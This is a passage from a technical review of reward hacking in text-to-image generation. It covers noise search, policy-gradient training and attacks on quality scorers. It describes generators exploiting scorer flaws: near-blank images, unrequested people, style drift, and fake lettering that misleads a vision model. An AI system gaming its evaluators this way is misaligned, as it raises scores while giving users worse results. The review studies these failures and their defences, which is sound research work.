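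The classifier grades each picture separately, so repetition doesn't lower the score. If huskies facing the camera get the highest confidence, every search for a husky will return one facing the camera. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, although each picture by itself may be better than before. The repetition is a problem only for someone who wants a varied collection rather than a single husky. When Ma and colleagues had the search pick pictures that minimised the FID of the growing set, FID improved substantially. That search optimised the same measure used to evaluate it, so the result shows only that a scorer for whole sets can preserve variety.

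### Trade-offs between scorers

The same team then tested FLUX.1-dev on the 200 DrawBench prompts. The table gives average scores for the images that best-of-96 selected. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used in any search, graded the images for accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance. The last column gives its overall grade out of 100.

| Score used for selection | LAION | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini |
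|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| LAION | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble of all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting on the LAION score lowered CLIPScore, and selecting on CLIPScore lowered the LAION score. Each loss was roughly a fifth of the gain from selecting on that score directly. Ma and colleagues suspect that the LAION predictor favours stylised pictures that stray from the prompt, while CLIPScore rewards a match with the prompt at the expense of visual appeal. They count these losses as verifier hacking too. But Gemini's grade, the closest measure in this experiment to a target judgement, rose in both cases. The losses therefore show that the two scorers disagree, but they are not clear evidence that either search went too far.

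The choice of scorer mattered more on T2I-CompBench, a set of prompts that test whether a picture has the right colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects. Selecting the best of 64 images by LAION score improved only spatial relations and lowered the other five category scores. Texture fell most, from 0.629 to 0.583. Selecting by ImageReward raised all six, with colour going from 0.769 to 0.830. Part of that gain may come from errors ImageReward shares with the test, which grades colour, shape and texture with a version of BLIP, the network ImageReward is built on. But ImageReward also did best on positions and counts, which the test grades with an unrelated object detector.

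### Averaging the scorers' rankings

The ensemble ranks the candidates separately by LAION score, CLIPScore and ImageReward, then keeps the image with the best average rank. Suppose one of 96 images ranks 1st, 60th and 50th, for an average of 37. It loses to an image that ranks 10th, 12th and 8th, for an average of 10. Using ranks also avoids having to combine scores that have different scales.

The ensemble's choices got the highest Gemini grade, but their gain on each scorer was smaller than the gain from selecting on that scorer alone. It was 46% as large for LAION, 55% for CLIPScore and 72% for ImageReward. On T2I-CompBench, the ensemble did worse than ImageReward alone in every category, presumably because a third of the weight went to the LAION predictor, which is little use for checking colours or counts. An ensemble of scorers with different purposes therefore suits a broad goal better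 than a narrow one.

When the search used the ensemble, Gemini's grade rose with each increase in budget, from 84.29 without search to 85.17 with 4 candidates, 86.42 with 16 and 88.08 with 64. Most of the improvement came from the vaguer criteria. With 64 candidates, originality rose by 7.8 points, emotional resonance by 5.4 and accuracy to the prompt by 4.5, while visual quality rose by only 0.6 and consistency did not change.

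### Random search compared with local search

Ma and colleagues expected local search to resist verifier hacking better than best-of-n, which they call random search, because it changes the noise only slightly at each step. On ImageNet, local search lost less variety, since each search ends near its own random starting point. This benefit depends on small steps. With a larger search radius, zero-order search raised the Inception Score further, but FID began to worsen once a search had used about 1,000 network evaluations, enough to generate only 20 images.

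The DrawBench results give no sign that local search finds a better kind of improvement than best-of-n, and at this budget it is mostly a weaker optimiser. Zero-order search and path search raised the LAION score slightly less than best-of-n did, and all three methods gained about 3.0 Gemini points per point of LAION score. When ImageReward was the target, best-of-n gained 4.6 Gemini points per point of score, compared with 3.6 for zero-order search and 3.9 for path search.

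### Whether fixed weights protect the images

Ma and colleagues argue that noise search cannot ruin individual images the way retraining can. They write that because the generator does not change, the selected images stay within the distribution it learned, and selection only shifts which images appear. They cite the small losses in their tests, about 2%.

The argument holds for best-of-n, which can only choose among images the generator already makes. Those may include images with rare flaws, such as the one-in-a-thousand flaw described earlier.

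A search that can change the noise freely has no such limit. Tang and colleagues showed this with Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which follows the score's gradient back to the noise. They trained a small diffusion model to produce points on a ring with a radius between 0.8 and 1.2, then optimised the noise to move the points towards a target about 2 from the centre. After 1,000 steps every point had left the ring. Keeping the weights fixed did not prevent this, because the optimised noise was unlike anything in the model's training.

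They found the same problem with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Starting from the prompt "black duck", they optimised the noise for brightness, the average value of all pixels. After 50 steps the duck was white.

Following a reward's gradient can raise the score far more than selecting among random samples. A later paper, *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025), tested several methods on 45 animal prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Best-of-50 raised the average LAION score from 5.37 to 6.11, while DNO, which uses the gradient, raised it to 9.04. If the scores for a prompt are roughly normal, the best-of-50 result implies a standard deviation of about 0.33. DNO's average is then 11 standard deviations above that of ordinary images, which no realistic number of random draws would reach.

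### Blank images without gradients

Gradient-free searches can also move the noise outside its normal range. Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, searched the noise added at every denoising step, mixing small moves with fresh random draws. When they allowed large moves, optimising for brightness sometimes gave completely white images, and optimising for JPEG file size gave images of a single colour. They attribute this to noise vectors far outside the usual Gaussian range. These images contradict the paper's statement elsewhere that gradient-free search keeps images within the generator's distribution.

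Ramesh and Mardani say that smaller moves easily prevent the problem, but at their recommended setting the average brightness of small ImageNet pictures still rose from 0.50 to 0.98, where 1 is pure white. If that is an average over all pixels, the pictures must have been almost entirely white. With Stable Diffusion, brightness rose from 0.48 to 0.71. Searching for small files led to the same few shortcuts for different prompts, such as blurring the picture, hiding or shrinking its subject, or turning a photograph into a cartoon.

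Jajal and colleagues had a similar result with evolutionary search. One of their evolution strategies, PGPE, reduced the average JPEG size to 18 kB, compared with 67 kB for best-of-240, but its images were consistently a single colour and lacked the details in the prompt. This version of the search rotates one fixed noise vector, but its general form can also shift the vector and so change its length. It is therefore unclear whether unusual noise caused these results.

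They also looked through the images from the best method for each of their other scorers, ImageReward, CLIP and HPS v2, and found only minor or isolated reward hacking, though an informal inspection could easily miss subtler flaws. The worst failures in these papers come from optimising brightness and file size, which do not depend on the prompt and have an obvious extreme. A blank picture is less likely to score well on a preference scorer.

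Schweiger and colleagues write that the adaptive steps of trust-region search keep it among realistic images. In their tests, images broke up into visible noise when the regions were too wide. The fixed weights alone did not prevent this, which suggests that the limits on step size keep the images realistic.

### A penalty for unusual noise

Tang and colleagues trace DNO's failures to noise that no longer looks random. The simplest property to check is the noise vector's length. Many searches rescale their vectors to the typical length, but this doesn't guarantee that the noise looks random. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the typical length is 128. A vector of 16,384 ones has exactly that length, but random sampling would never produce it.

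Their test cuts the noise vector into m short pieces of k numbers each, with k = 2 by default. It then computes two quantities:

- M₁, the length of the average piece, which should be close to zero
- M₂, the distance between the pieces' covariance matrix and the identity matrix, which should also be close to zero

Standard results on Gaussian vectors limit the probability that random noise would give values at least this large:

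p₁ = min{1, 2·exp(−m·M₁²/(2k))}

p₂ = min{1, 2·exp(−m·a²/2)}, where a = max{√(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m), 0}.

(The paper evidently prints a maximum by mistake where each outer minimum should be.) For the vector of ones, M₁ is √2 and p₁ is 2·exp(−4096). A vector of zeros passes the first test because its average is zero, but it has no variance, so M₂ is 1 and p₂ is about 2·exp(−651).

Gaussian noise has the same distribution in any order, so Tang and colleagues shuffle the coordinates with a random permutation Π and average over many shuffles. The search then maximises

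R(F(z)) + γ · E_Π[ln p₁(Πz) + ln p₂(Πz)],

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. For ordinary noise both probabilities are at or near 1, so the penalty is close to zero. It grows quickly once the noise becomes atypical.

The shuffling has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. If all orders are equally likely, the average penalty depends only on which numbers the vector contains, not on their order. Sorting ordinary noise from smallest to largest would therefore leave the average penalty unchanged, even though the result would be a smooth ramp quite unlike the generator's training inputs.

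The team tested the penalty with scores that conflicted with the prompt, optimising brightness for black animals and darkness for white ones. With the penalty, the score rose slightly more slowly, but the images matched the prompt better throughout, as measured by two other models. At equal brightness, the animals were more likely to keep the colour given in the prompt.

The effect was smaller with preference scorers. When the target was the LAION score, the penalty stopped HPS v2 and PickScore from falling without noticeably slowing the rise in the LAION score. This is only modest evidence that the pictures stayed good, because all three scorers build on CLIP.

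### Constraining the images instead

Zhai and colleagues measured the 9.04 for DNO in runs that used this penalty. For the prompt "generate an image of a fly", the optimised picture had a high LAION score but showed no fly. They conclude that constraining the noise is not enough and that the search must constrain the images directly.

Their theoretical argument is that nearby noise vectors can give very different images. They prove it for a toy generator that multiplies a number by θ at each step and adds fresh noise with variance σ². After many steps, the KL divergence between the outputs from two starting points z₁ and z₂ is about

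(θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)² / (2σ²),

which can be large even for close starting points if θ is large. The proof is correct, but it does not address the penalty of Tang and colleagues, which permits a move to a completely different vector as long as that vector looks like ordinary noise. A different image is also not necessarily a bad one, since two random draws usually give different and equally acceptable pictures. The missing fly is better evidence against the noise penalty than the proof is.

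MIRA adds a penalty that compares the denoising path from the optimised noise z with the path from the original noise z₀. At each step t, the generator's network estimates a direction s_t that leads from the partly denoised image towards more likely ones. MIRA minimises

−R(F(z)) + β · E[Σ σ_t² (‖s_t(z₀)‖² − ‖s_t(z)‖²)],

where σ_t² is the noise variance at step t and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum stands in for the KL divergence between the images from z and those from z₀, which is impractical to compute. It is a rough substitute, because a true divergence is never negative and this sum can be. Zhai and colleagues did observe small negative values and put them down to sampling error.

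The penalty kept MIRA's images closer to a reference set of 900 ordinary images. Their measured distance from the set was 0.063, compared with 0.281 for DNO's images.

A second version, MIRA-DPO, works with scorers that have no gradient. It generates two images, compares their scores and adjusts both noise vectors accordingly, though it still needs gradients through the generator. When the goal was a small JPEG file, DNO's picture of a blue pig became nearly blank, while MIRA-DPO's remained recognisable.

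### What the image constraint cost

The table shows the results on the 45 animal prompts with the LAION score as the target. CLIPScore is on a different scale here than in Ma and colleagues' work. The last column shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred the result to an unoptimised image.

| Method | LAION score | CLIPScore | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.37 | – | – |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 56% |
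| DNO with noise penalty | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

MIRA's gain in LAION score was only 8% of DNO's. It was also smaller than best-of-50's, even though MIRA took five minutes per image and best-of-50 took under two. MIRA came much closer to DNO on the artificial targets, reaching 87% of DNO's gain in brightness and 84% in darkness.

It is unclear from the low LAION score whether MIRA finds better images or only optimises less. Increasing β lowered the score and improved the match with the prompt, and Zhai and colleagues note that stopping early would do the same. In the language experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. A fair test would compare MIRA with a DNO run stopped at a LAION score of 5.65, but the head-to-head comparisons use DNO's images after all 50 steps.

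MIRA also had little or no lead over simpler methods. When the methods were given equal running time, GPT-4o chose MIRA's output over best-of-50's for 53% of prompts, but it chose the output of DAS, a resampling method, over MIRA's for 62%.

### Judgements by models and by people

Most of the evidence on noise search comes from evaluations by other models. Ma and colleagues used Gemini, held-out scorers and automatic tests of composition, and Tang and colleagues used held-out scorers and models that match images to text. Ramesh and Mardani reported the same scores they had optimised, alongside example pictures, and Schweiger and colleagues also used the optimised score in their main comparison. Jajal and colleagues inspected their own images. Zhai and colleagues used both GPT-4o and 100 volunteers as evaluators.

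The GPT-4o percentages in the table correspond to 25, 19 and 27 wins out of 45. All three are compatible with an even split, so they do not establish that DNO made the images worse than no search, or that MIRA made them better. The instructions also told GPT-4o to avoid overly vibrant colours, extreme sharpening and stylised shapes where possible. Heavy optimisation of the LAION score tends to produce these features, so the instructions favoured MIRA.

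The volunteers, who received no such list, saw two images for the same prompt and chose the one they would rather have, weighing faithfulness to the prompt against looks. For images optimised for the LAION score on Stable Diffusion 1.5, they preferred MIRA to DNO 80.3% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 80.0%. With the larger generator SDXL and HPS v2 as the target, they preferred MIRA only 55.8% of the time. This may be because HPS v2 takes the prompt into account, making it harder for images that ignore the prompt to score well, but the generator and the prompts also changed. In a third test, using the fast generator SDXL-Turbo, volunteers preferred MIRA to another gradient method, ReNO, 63.4% of the time.

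Many volunteers preferred MIRA's milder changes to DNO's on the animal pictures. But all three tests compared one optimised image with another, so they don't show whether volunteers would also have preferred unoptimised images to DNO's.

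## Experiments that train the generator on the score

Training on the score changes the generator's weights, so every later image benefits without further scoring, whereas a noise search has to start again for each image. A training run with 20,000 queries would cost about $9.60 at Replicate's price for the aesthetic predictor. But if the generator learns to exploit a flaw in the scorer, every later image may be affected.

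### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

A policy gradient trains a generator using score values alone. The generator must make random choices, and many diffusion samplers make one at every step. The network predicts a mean for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds a little noise. Let y₀ be the starting noise and y₁, …, y_T the partial images that follow, ending with the finished image y_T. Each y_{k+1} is drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ_θ(y_k) and standard deviation σ_k, where θ are the network's weights. The mean also depends on the prompt and the step number. In reinforcement learning terms, y_k is the state, y_{k+1} is the action, and the reward comes only after the last step.

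Changing θ changes how likely each path from noise to image is, but not the score of the image at the end of a given path. The gradient of the expected score J is therefore

∇J(θ) = E[ R(y_T) · Σ_k ∇_θ ln p_θ(y_{k+1} | y_k) ],

which never differentiates the scorer R. Statisticians call this the score-function estimator. Their "score" is the gradient of a log-probability and has nothing to do with the scorer.

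For a Gaussian step, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (y_{k+1} − μ_θ(y_k))/σ_k². Suppose one coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two runs draw 0.8 and −0.5, producing images that score 6 and 5 respectively. Subtracting the average score leaves 0.5 and −0.5, so the estimated gradient is (0.5 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × (−0.5))/2 = 0.325, and the update should raise the mean. The evolution strategies described earlier use the same formula, but they adjust the noise for a single image, while a policy gradient changes weights that affect every prompt.

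Black and colleagues called their version of this method denoising diffusion policy optimisation, or DDPO. Because generating images is slow, they made four weight updates from each batch of 256. After the first update, the images come from a slightly outdated generator. The algorithm corrects for this with the ratio w between a step's probability under the new weights and its probability under the old ones. The correction becomes unreliable when w is far from 1, so the algorithm maximises a clipped objective at each step:

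min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ).

Here A is the image's score after subtracting the prompt's running average and dividing by its standard deviation. Black and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, which is very small for reinforcement learning. If an image scored above average, making its steps more likely improves the objective only until w reaches 1.0001. Clipping restrains the change in each round, but a run of 50,000 images has 195 rounds, and the changes can add up.

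### What DDPO taught Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what remained when it was trained to produce small JPEG files. When it was trained to raise the LAION aesthetic score, its animal pictures changed from natural-looking images to artistic drawings. For the prompt "wolf", 20,000 queries raised the average LAION score from 5.95 to 6.63. A method that used the LAION predictor's gradient while generating each image reached 6.14 and took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for the trained generator.

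The third kind of reward measured how well a description of the image by LLaVA, a vision-language model, matched the prompt. The prompts asked for animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The original generator never succeeded with some of them, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", so best-of-n would have had no successful image to select. Black and colleagues attribute the later progress on such prompts to what the generator learned from easier ones. Training also improved results for animals and activities outside the training prompts, such as a duck taking an exam.

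Nearly all of these pictures became more cartoon-like, though nobody had asked for that style. Black and colleagues suggest that this happened because most pictures of animals doing human activities are cartoons, or because LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily. In the second case, the generator would have changed style to suit the scorer.

The noise and the "sixx ttutttas" lettering described earlier also came from DDPO. Using written words to mislead a vision model is called a typographic attack. Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent such results. They chose their example pictures by inspecting the checkpoints and taking the last one before the images deteriorated, so the pictures show DDPO's results with a person deciding when to stop training.

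### Janus-Pro under four scores

Hong and colleagues compared the effects of different scores on one family of generators. They trained Janus-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that builds an image from a sequence of discrete tokens. Choosing a token takes the place of a denoising step, and reinforcement learning works in much the same way. The training scores were:

- HPS, as a measure of human preference
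- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training lasted about 3,000 steps, though with HPS alone the measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Each run mostly improved the scores related to its own goal. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM lowered the preference and aesthetic scores. Training on HPS raised the LAION score but lowered the scores for getting the requested objects and relations right. PickScore and two other general scorers did not rise consistently in any run. Training on the combined score gave steadier and more moderate gains.

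The images changed in ways that fit these scores. Training on HPS led to vivid backgrounds and unrealistically saturated colours, while training on Grounding DINO and ORM led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. A simpler scene is not necessarily worse, and a falling aesthetic score may reflect only the change in style. But all four runs also produced structural defects that would be faults in an ordinary picture of any style, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

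The 202 pairs of clean and defective images described earlier help explain why training did not remove defects. HPS scored the clean image higher 53% of the time, which is about chance, and the LAION predictor did so only 42% of the time. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. When these two did distinguish the images, they were right about three quarters of the time. Training on these scorers therefore usually does not discourage defects, and training on the LAION score may encourage them.

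### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues then built a scorer for such defects without training a new network. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model, and searched for the best question to ask it:

1. Start with a simple question about whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts.
2. Ask it about roughly 200 labelled images and collect the wrong answers.
3. Have a language model explain the errors and write improved questions.
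4. Keep the questions that best predict the labels, and repeat from step 2.

The final question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the total for "yes" and "no":

ArtifactReward = p_no / (p_yes + p_no).

It scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, with two ties, for an accuracy of 80%. The next best scorer, ImageReward, reached 68%. However, Hong and colleagues do not say whether the test pairs were separate from the images used to tune the question, so 80% may be too high.

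Adding ArtifactReward to the training score improved results on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the images. The overall grade is 70% consistency with the prompt, 20% realism and 10% aesthetics. Where the table has two numbers, the second is the result with ArtifactReward added.

| Training score | Realism, 1B model | Overall, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Overall, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
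| None | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.359 → 0.380 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.329 → 0.382 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.370 → 0.396 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.379 → 0.401 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.516 → 0.523 |

The table complicates the paper's account of reward hacking. For the 1-billion-parameter model, training on any of the scores raised GPT-4o's grade for realism, even without ArtifactReward. The small model may have been so poor at first that training helped more than it harmed, or GPT-4o may also miss many defects.

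Training the 7-billion-parameter model on HPS gave much better evidence of over-optimisation. The model's aesthetic grade rose from 0.553 to 0.653, but its grades for realism, consistency with the prompt and overall quality fell. It also scored below the untrained model on two further benchmarks. Adding ArtifactReward raised its WISE score above the untrained model's but reduced the aesthetic gain.

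All the judges in these tests are models. The study also does not show what happens when a generator trains against ArtifactReward for much longer, and the generator might learn to produce defects that ArtifactReward's question does not cover.

### Unrequested people, changed styles and garbled text

Other studies from 2026 report similar problems in flow models. A flow model normally adds no randomness after the starting noise, so it lacks the step probabilities needed to compute a policy gradient. Flow-GRPO, a widely used training method, solves this by adding noise during generation. It also compares each image's score with the average for a group of images from the same prompt.

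Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, used a fast version of Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on scores from DiNa-LRM, which reuses the internal features of a diffusion model. PickScore, which they held out, rose with the training score at first, but later stalled or fell while the training score levelled off or fluctuated. By step 780, the generator was adding people the prompt did not mention and drifting towards animation when the prompt did not ask for realism.

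Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, trained the same generator on HPSv3, and it also added people that the prompts hadn't requested. After 500 steps, the generator responded to a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball with a picture that included a person, and HPSv3 still scored it highly. Shared training data may explain why both scorers favoured people, since Liu and colleagues trained DiNa-LRM on comparisons from the HPSv3 dataset.

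The same HPSv3 training raised scores on one independent benchmark and lowered them on another. On TIIF, which tests how well images follow instructions, the score for short prompts rose from 65.3 to 68.8. On UniGenBench++, which also tests how well images match their prompts, the overall score fell from 61.0 to 58.8, and the score for prompts that specify a style fell from 87.6 to 81.2.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, found a drift in the opposite direction. They work at Arena, a company that ranks image generators by blind public votes. They trained FLUX.2-dev, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and then examined 205 failures. The generator repeatedly put meaningless lettering on objects such as a napkin, and it made photorealistic pictures when the prompt asked for another style, such as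 that of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow.

If a user asks for an Elsa Beskow illustration and gets a photograph, the picture is wrong, however good the photograph is. If the prompt names no style, a drift towards photographs or animation may be an improvement, but only viewers can judge whether it is. Even a style that most viewers like can be a loss if it replaces variety and gives every user a similar look.

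### KL penalties

For a generator that works in denoising steps, the KL penalty has a simple form. When the trained and original generators add the same amount of noise at a step, the divergence for that step is

‖μ_θ(y_k) − μ₀(y_k)‖² / (2σ_k²),

where μ₀ is the mean predicted by the frozen original. The penalty is a multiple of the sum of these terms over all steps. It depends only on how far the prediction moved, so correcting a malformed hand can cost as much as adding an extra finger.

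Liu and colleagues write that KL penalties and clipping made Flow-GRPO more stable and delayed the hacking, but they give no figures. Ban and colleagues list a small KL penalty in their settings for both generators, yet training on a preference score alone still made the images follow the prompts less closely. In the language experiments the KL penalty acted like early stopping, so a larger penalty might have prevented this damage by preventing most of the training.

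Black and colleagues used no KL penalty and reached higher ImageReward scores than DPOK, a similar method with a penalty, on all four test prompts. That comparison does not show which method made better pictures, because ImageReward was also the training score.

### Comparisons instead of scores

Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's scores can turn trivial differences into strong training signals. If four images score 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 and 7.04, their normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for images that score 4, 5, 6 and 7. When a prompt's images are nearly equal in quality, the generator may therefore learn mostly from the scorer's random errors. Ban and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 48 prompts.

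A pairwise reward avoids the scale. A judge compares the images for a prompt two at a time, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. If the judge can declare ties, images of equal quality all receive 50%, and the generator learns nothing from them. However, with 24 images for each of 48 prompts, as in Ban's experiments, a round of training would need 13,248 comparisons instead of 1,152 scores, and twice as many if the judge has to compare each pair in both orders.

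Pairwise rewards also do not remove shared biases. A judge that favours pictures of people will still favour them when it compares two pictures. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, the proxies compared two stories, but training still raised the gold rating and then lowered it.

### Rubric rewards

A rubric reward divides the judgement into explicit criteria. Kao and colleagues derive the criteria from only 256 human choices between images. A vision-language model explains why people preferred the winner of each pair and turns its explanations into general criteria. A second model then estimates the probability s_j that an image meets each criterion j. The reward is

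R(x) = Σ w_j s_j(x), with all w_j > 0,

and a regression chooses weights that best predict the human choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. A penalty on the size of the weights removes criteria that add little. The procedure then looks for pairs that the rubric still ranks wrongly and uses them to write new criteria.

Training with Flow-GRPO on a rubric learned from HPSv3's data raised short-prompt scores on both independent benchmarks, from 65.3 to 71.6 on TIIF and from 61.0 to 62.7 on UniGenBench++. The rubric was a better training score than HPSv3, even though it predicted human choices on HPSv3's own test set much less accurately (63.9% against 74.0%). This fits the earlier finding that accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how a scorer behaves under training.

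Kao and colleagues also asked 30 people to choose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. Participants chose the image from rubric training 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The published margin of error, about four points, is probably too small because the 600 choices cover only 20 prompts. The overall figure also doesn't show whether training on the ordinary scorer made the images better or worse than the original generator's.

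Ban and colleagues used a language model to turn 10,000 prompts into separate checklists, with about 182,000 yes-or-no questions in total. For each generated image, a vision-language model answers the prompt's questions, and the faithfulness score is the share answered "yes". If an image contains no skulls, a question about whether the skulls are tiny automatically counts as a "no".

Extra objects can raise the checklist score by making the requested content easier to recognise. One prompt asked for children's toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the trained generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues therefore added questions about unwanted content. When they applied these to every prompt, the generator also removed harmless background detail, so they limited the questions to prompts that clearly called for strict adherence.

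The generator was trained with DiffusionNFT, which, like clipped policy-gradient methods, uses only score values. It adds noise to generated images and trains the network to reproduce those that scored above average and move away from the others. The preference score came from either Arena's scorer, trained on about five million votes, or PickScore. The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained generator's image to one from the original FLUX.2.

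| Training score | Arena scorer | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Checklist alone | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| With limits on unwanted content | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| With vetoes as well | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% | 62.6% |

(The text of the paper gives the limits on unwanted content a gain of 7.1 and 4.9 points, but the published win rates differ by only 5.3 and 0.4.)

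Training on preference alone did not beat the original generator, even though each figure comes from the best of five checkpoints. The training score kept rising while Gemini's ratings of faithfulness to the prompt fell. For Ideogram 4, the stronger generator to begin with, training on preference without the checklist reduced the win rate to 26.6% with Arena's scorer. A strong generator probably has less room for real improvement, so more of any gain in score comes from the scorer's errors.

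### Vetoes and comparison with the original generator

The vetoes target the garbled text and unwanted photorealism that Ban and colleagues had found. A vision-language model can recognise garbled text in a single image. Excessive realism is harder to judge from one image, so the model compares the picture with the frozen original generator's picture for the same prompt and picks the more photorealistic one. It judges each pair in both orders. This comparison applies only when the prompt asks for a style other than photography.

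If a test finds a problem, the image loses any positive preference score:

P′ = P − v · max(P, 0),

where P is the normalised preference score and v is 1 if any test found a problem and 0 otherwise. A score of 1.4 becomes 0, while a score of −0.6 stays the same. Passing the tests earns nothing. When Ban and colleagues gave points for passing, the win rate with Arena's scorer was only 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. Points for passing create another score to exploit. For example, an image with no lettering always passes the test for garbled text.

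The overall win rate was 64.2% without the vetoes and 63.5% with them, a difference well within the margin of error. With the vetoes, the generator won more often on clean text and faithfulness but less often on composition. Averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without vetoes gave the best result.

In Arena's public votes, where people compare outputs, the original FLUX.2 was rated 1,133, the version trained without vetoes 1,190, and the averaged version, which uses the complete method, 1,202. The complete method clearly improved on the original, since a 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The 12-point difference between the two trained versions is within the margin of error, so it is unclear from these votes whether the vetoes helped. Arena did not report votes for a generator trained on preference alone.

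### Whether a missing gradient protects the generator

Hong and colleagues mention a hypothesis from earlier work that training on reward gradients is more prone to hacking than reinforcement learning because it uses the scorer's gradient directly. A plausible reason is that this gradient can point to a faint pattern, spread across thousands of pixels, that raises the score without improving the picture. Policy-gradient methods have to find useful changes among random samples, where such a pattern would be hard to detect.

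When the scorer is differentiable, policy-gradient reinforcement learning and training on reward gradients both estimate the gradient of the expected score. If the reward gradient is computed through every denoising step, the two estimates have the same average direction, and the policy gradient is only noisier. With enough samples and a long enough run, reinforcement learning can therefore be expected to exploit many of the same flaws in the scorer. In practice the methods differ more, because reinforcement learning clips its updates and reward-gradient methods often differentiate through only the last few steps.

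In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradients of CLIP's score to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, differentiating through the last two denoising steps. After 200 training steps, CLIP's score had risen by 3.4%, and two preference scores, HPS and HP, had barely changed. After 400 steps, CLIP's score was up 7.3%, but HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%.

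Ba and colleagues blame such declines partly on a loss of the form C − R(x), which sets the same target C for every prompt although some prompts allow higher scores than others. That explanation cannot be right as written, because C is a constant and does not affect the gradient. However, the loss does lack a point at which training should stop. Their method provides one by generating 50 images per prompt in advance and training towards the best combinations of scores among them. It also uses GPT-4o to detect scorers that the generator has begun to exploit, and drops them.

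Human judges preferred images from this method to the original generator's 76% of the time, and scores from three held-out scorers also rose slightly. The study used 300 prompts, but every published percentage matches a whole number of wins out of 93, so the sample may be smaller. Even with 93 comparisons, 76% is well above an even split. Training on reward gradients can therefore improve images when it includes safeguards.

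Black-box training, which uses only score values and not the scorer's gradient, can still lead to reward hacking. It produced noise and false lettering with DDPO, defects in Janus-Pro's images, and unrequested people with Flow-GRPO. These examples do not show whether black-box training is hacked less often than training that uses the gradient.

Liu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on DiNa-LRM with reward gradients and, separately, with Flow-GRPO. With reward gradients, PickScore rose along with the training score for all 150 steps, and they saw no obvious hacking. With Flow-GRPO, they found unrequested people and animation by step 780. By then they had scored about 450,000 images in the Flow-GRPO run, compared with about 38,000 in the gradient run, which may explain why the results appear to contradict the hypothesis. A fair test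 would compare the two generators at equal training scores and ask people which images they prefer.

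## Attacks on quality scorers and what human viewers saw

In an attack, researchers alter an image or video to raise its score. The more careful studies then ask people how the altered version looks. Viewers can compare the same scene before and after, so their taste in subjects doesn't affect the result. If the score has risen but viewers see no improvement, the attack has exposed a flaw in the scorer.

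VMAF, a scorer for video, has been a target of attacks since at least 2019. Netflix developed it to predict how good a compressed video looks to viewers. It is a full-reference scorer, meaning that it compares a video with the original. Scorers for generated images can't do this because there is no original. VMAF computes several simpler measures for each frame and combines them using a function fitted to viewers' average ratings by support vector regression. Scores normally run from 0 to 100. According to Fora Soft, a video software company, the smallest difference most viewers notice is about 6 points.

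### A score that rises with contrast

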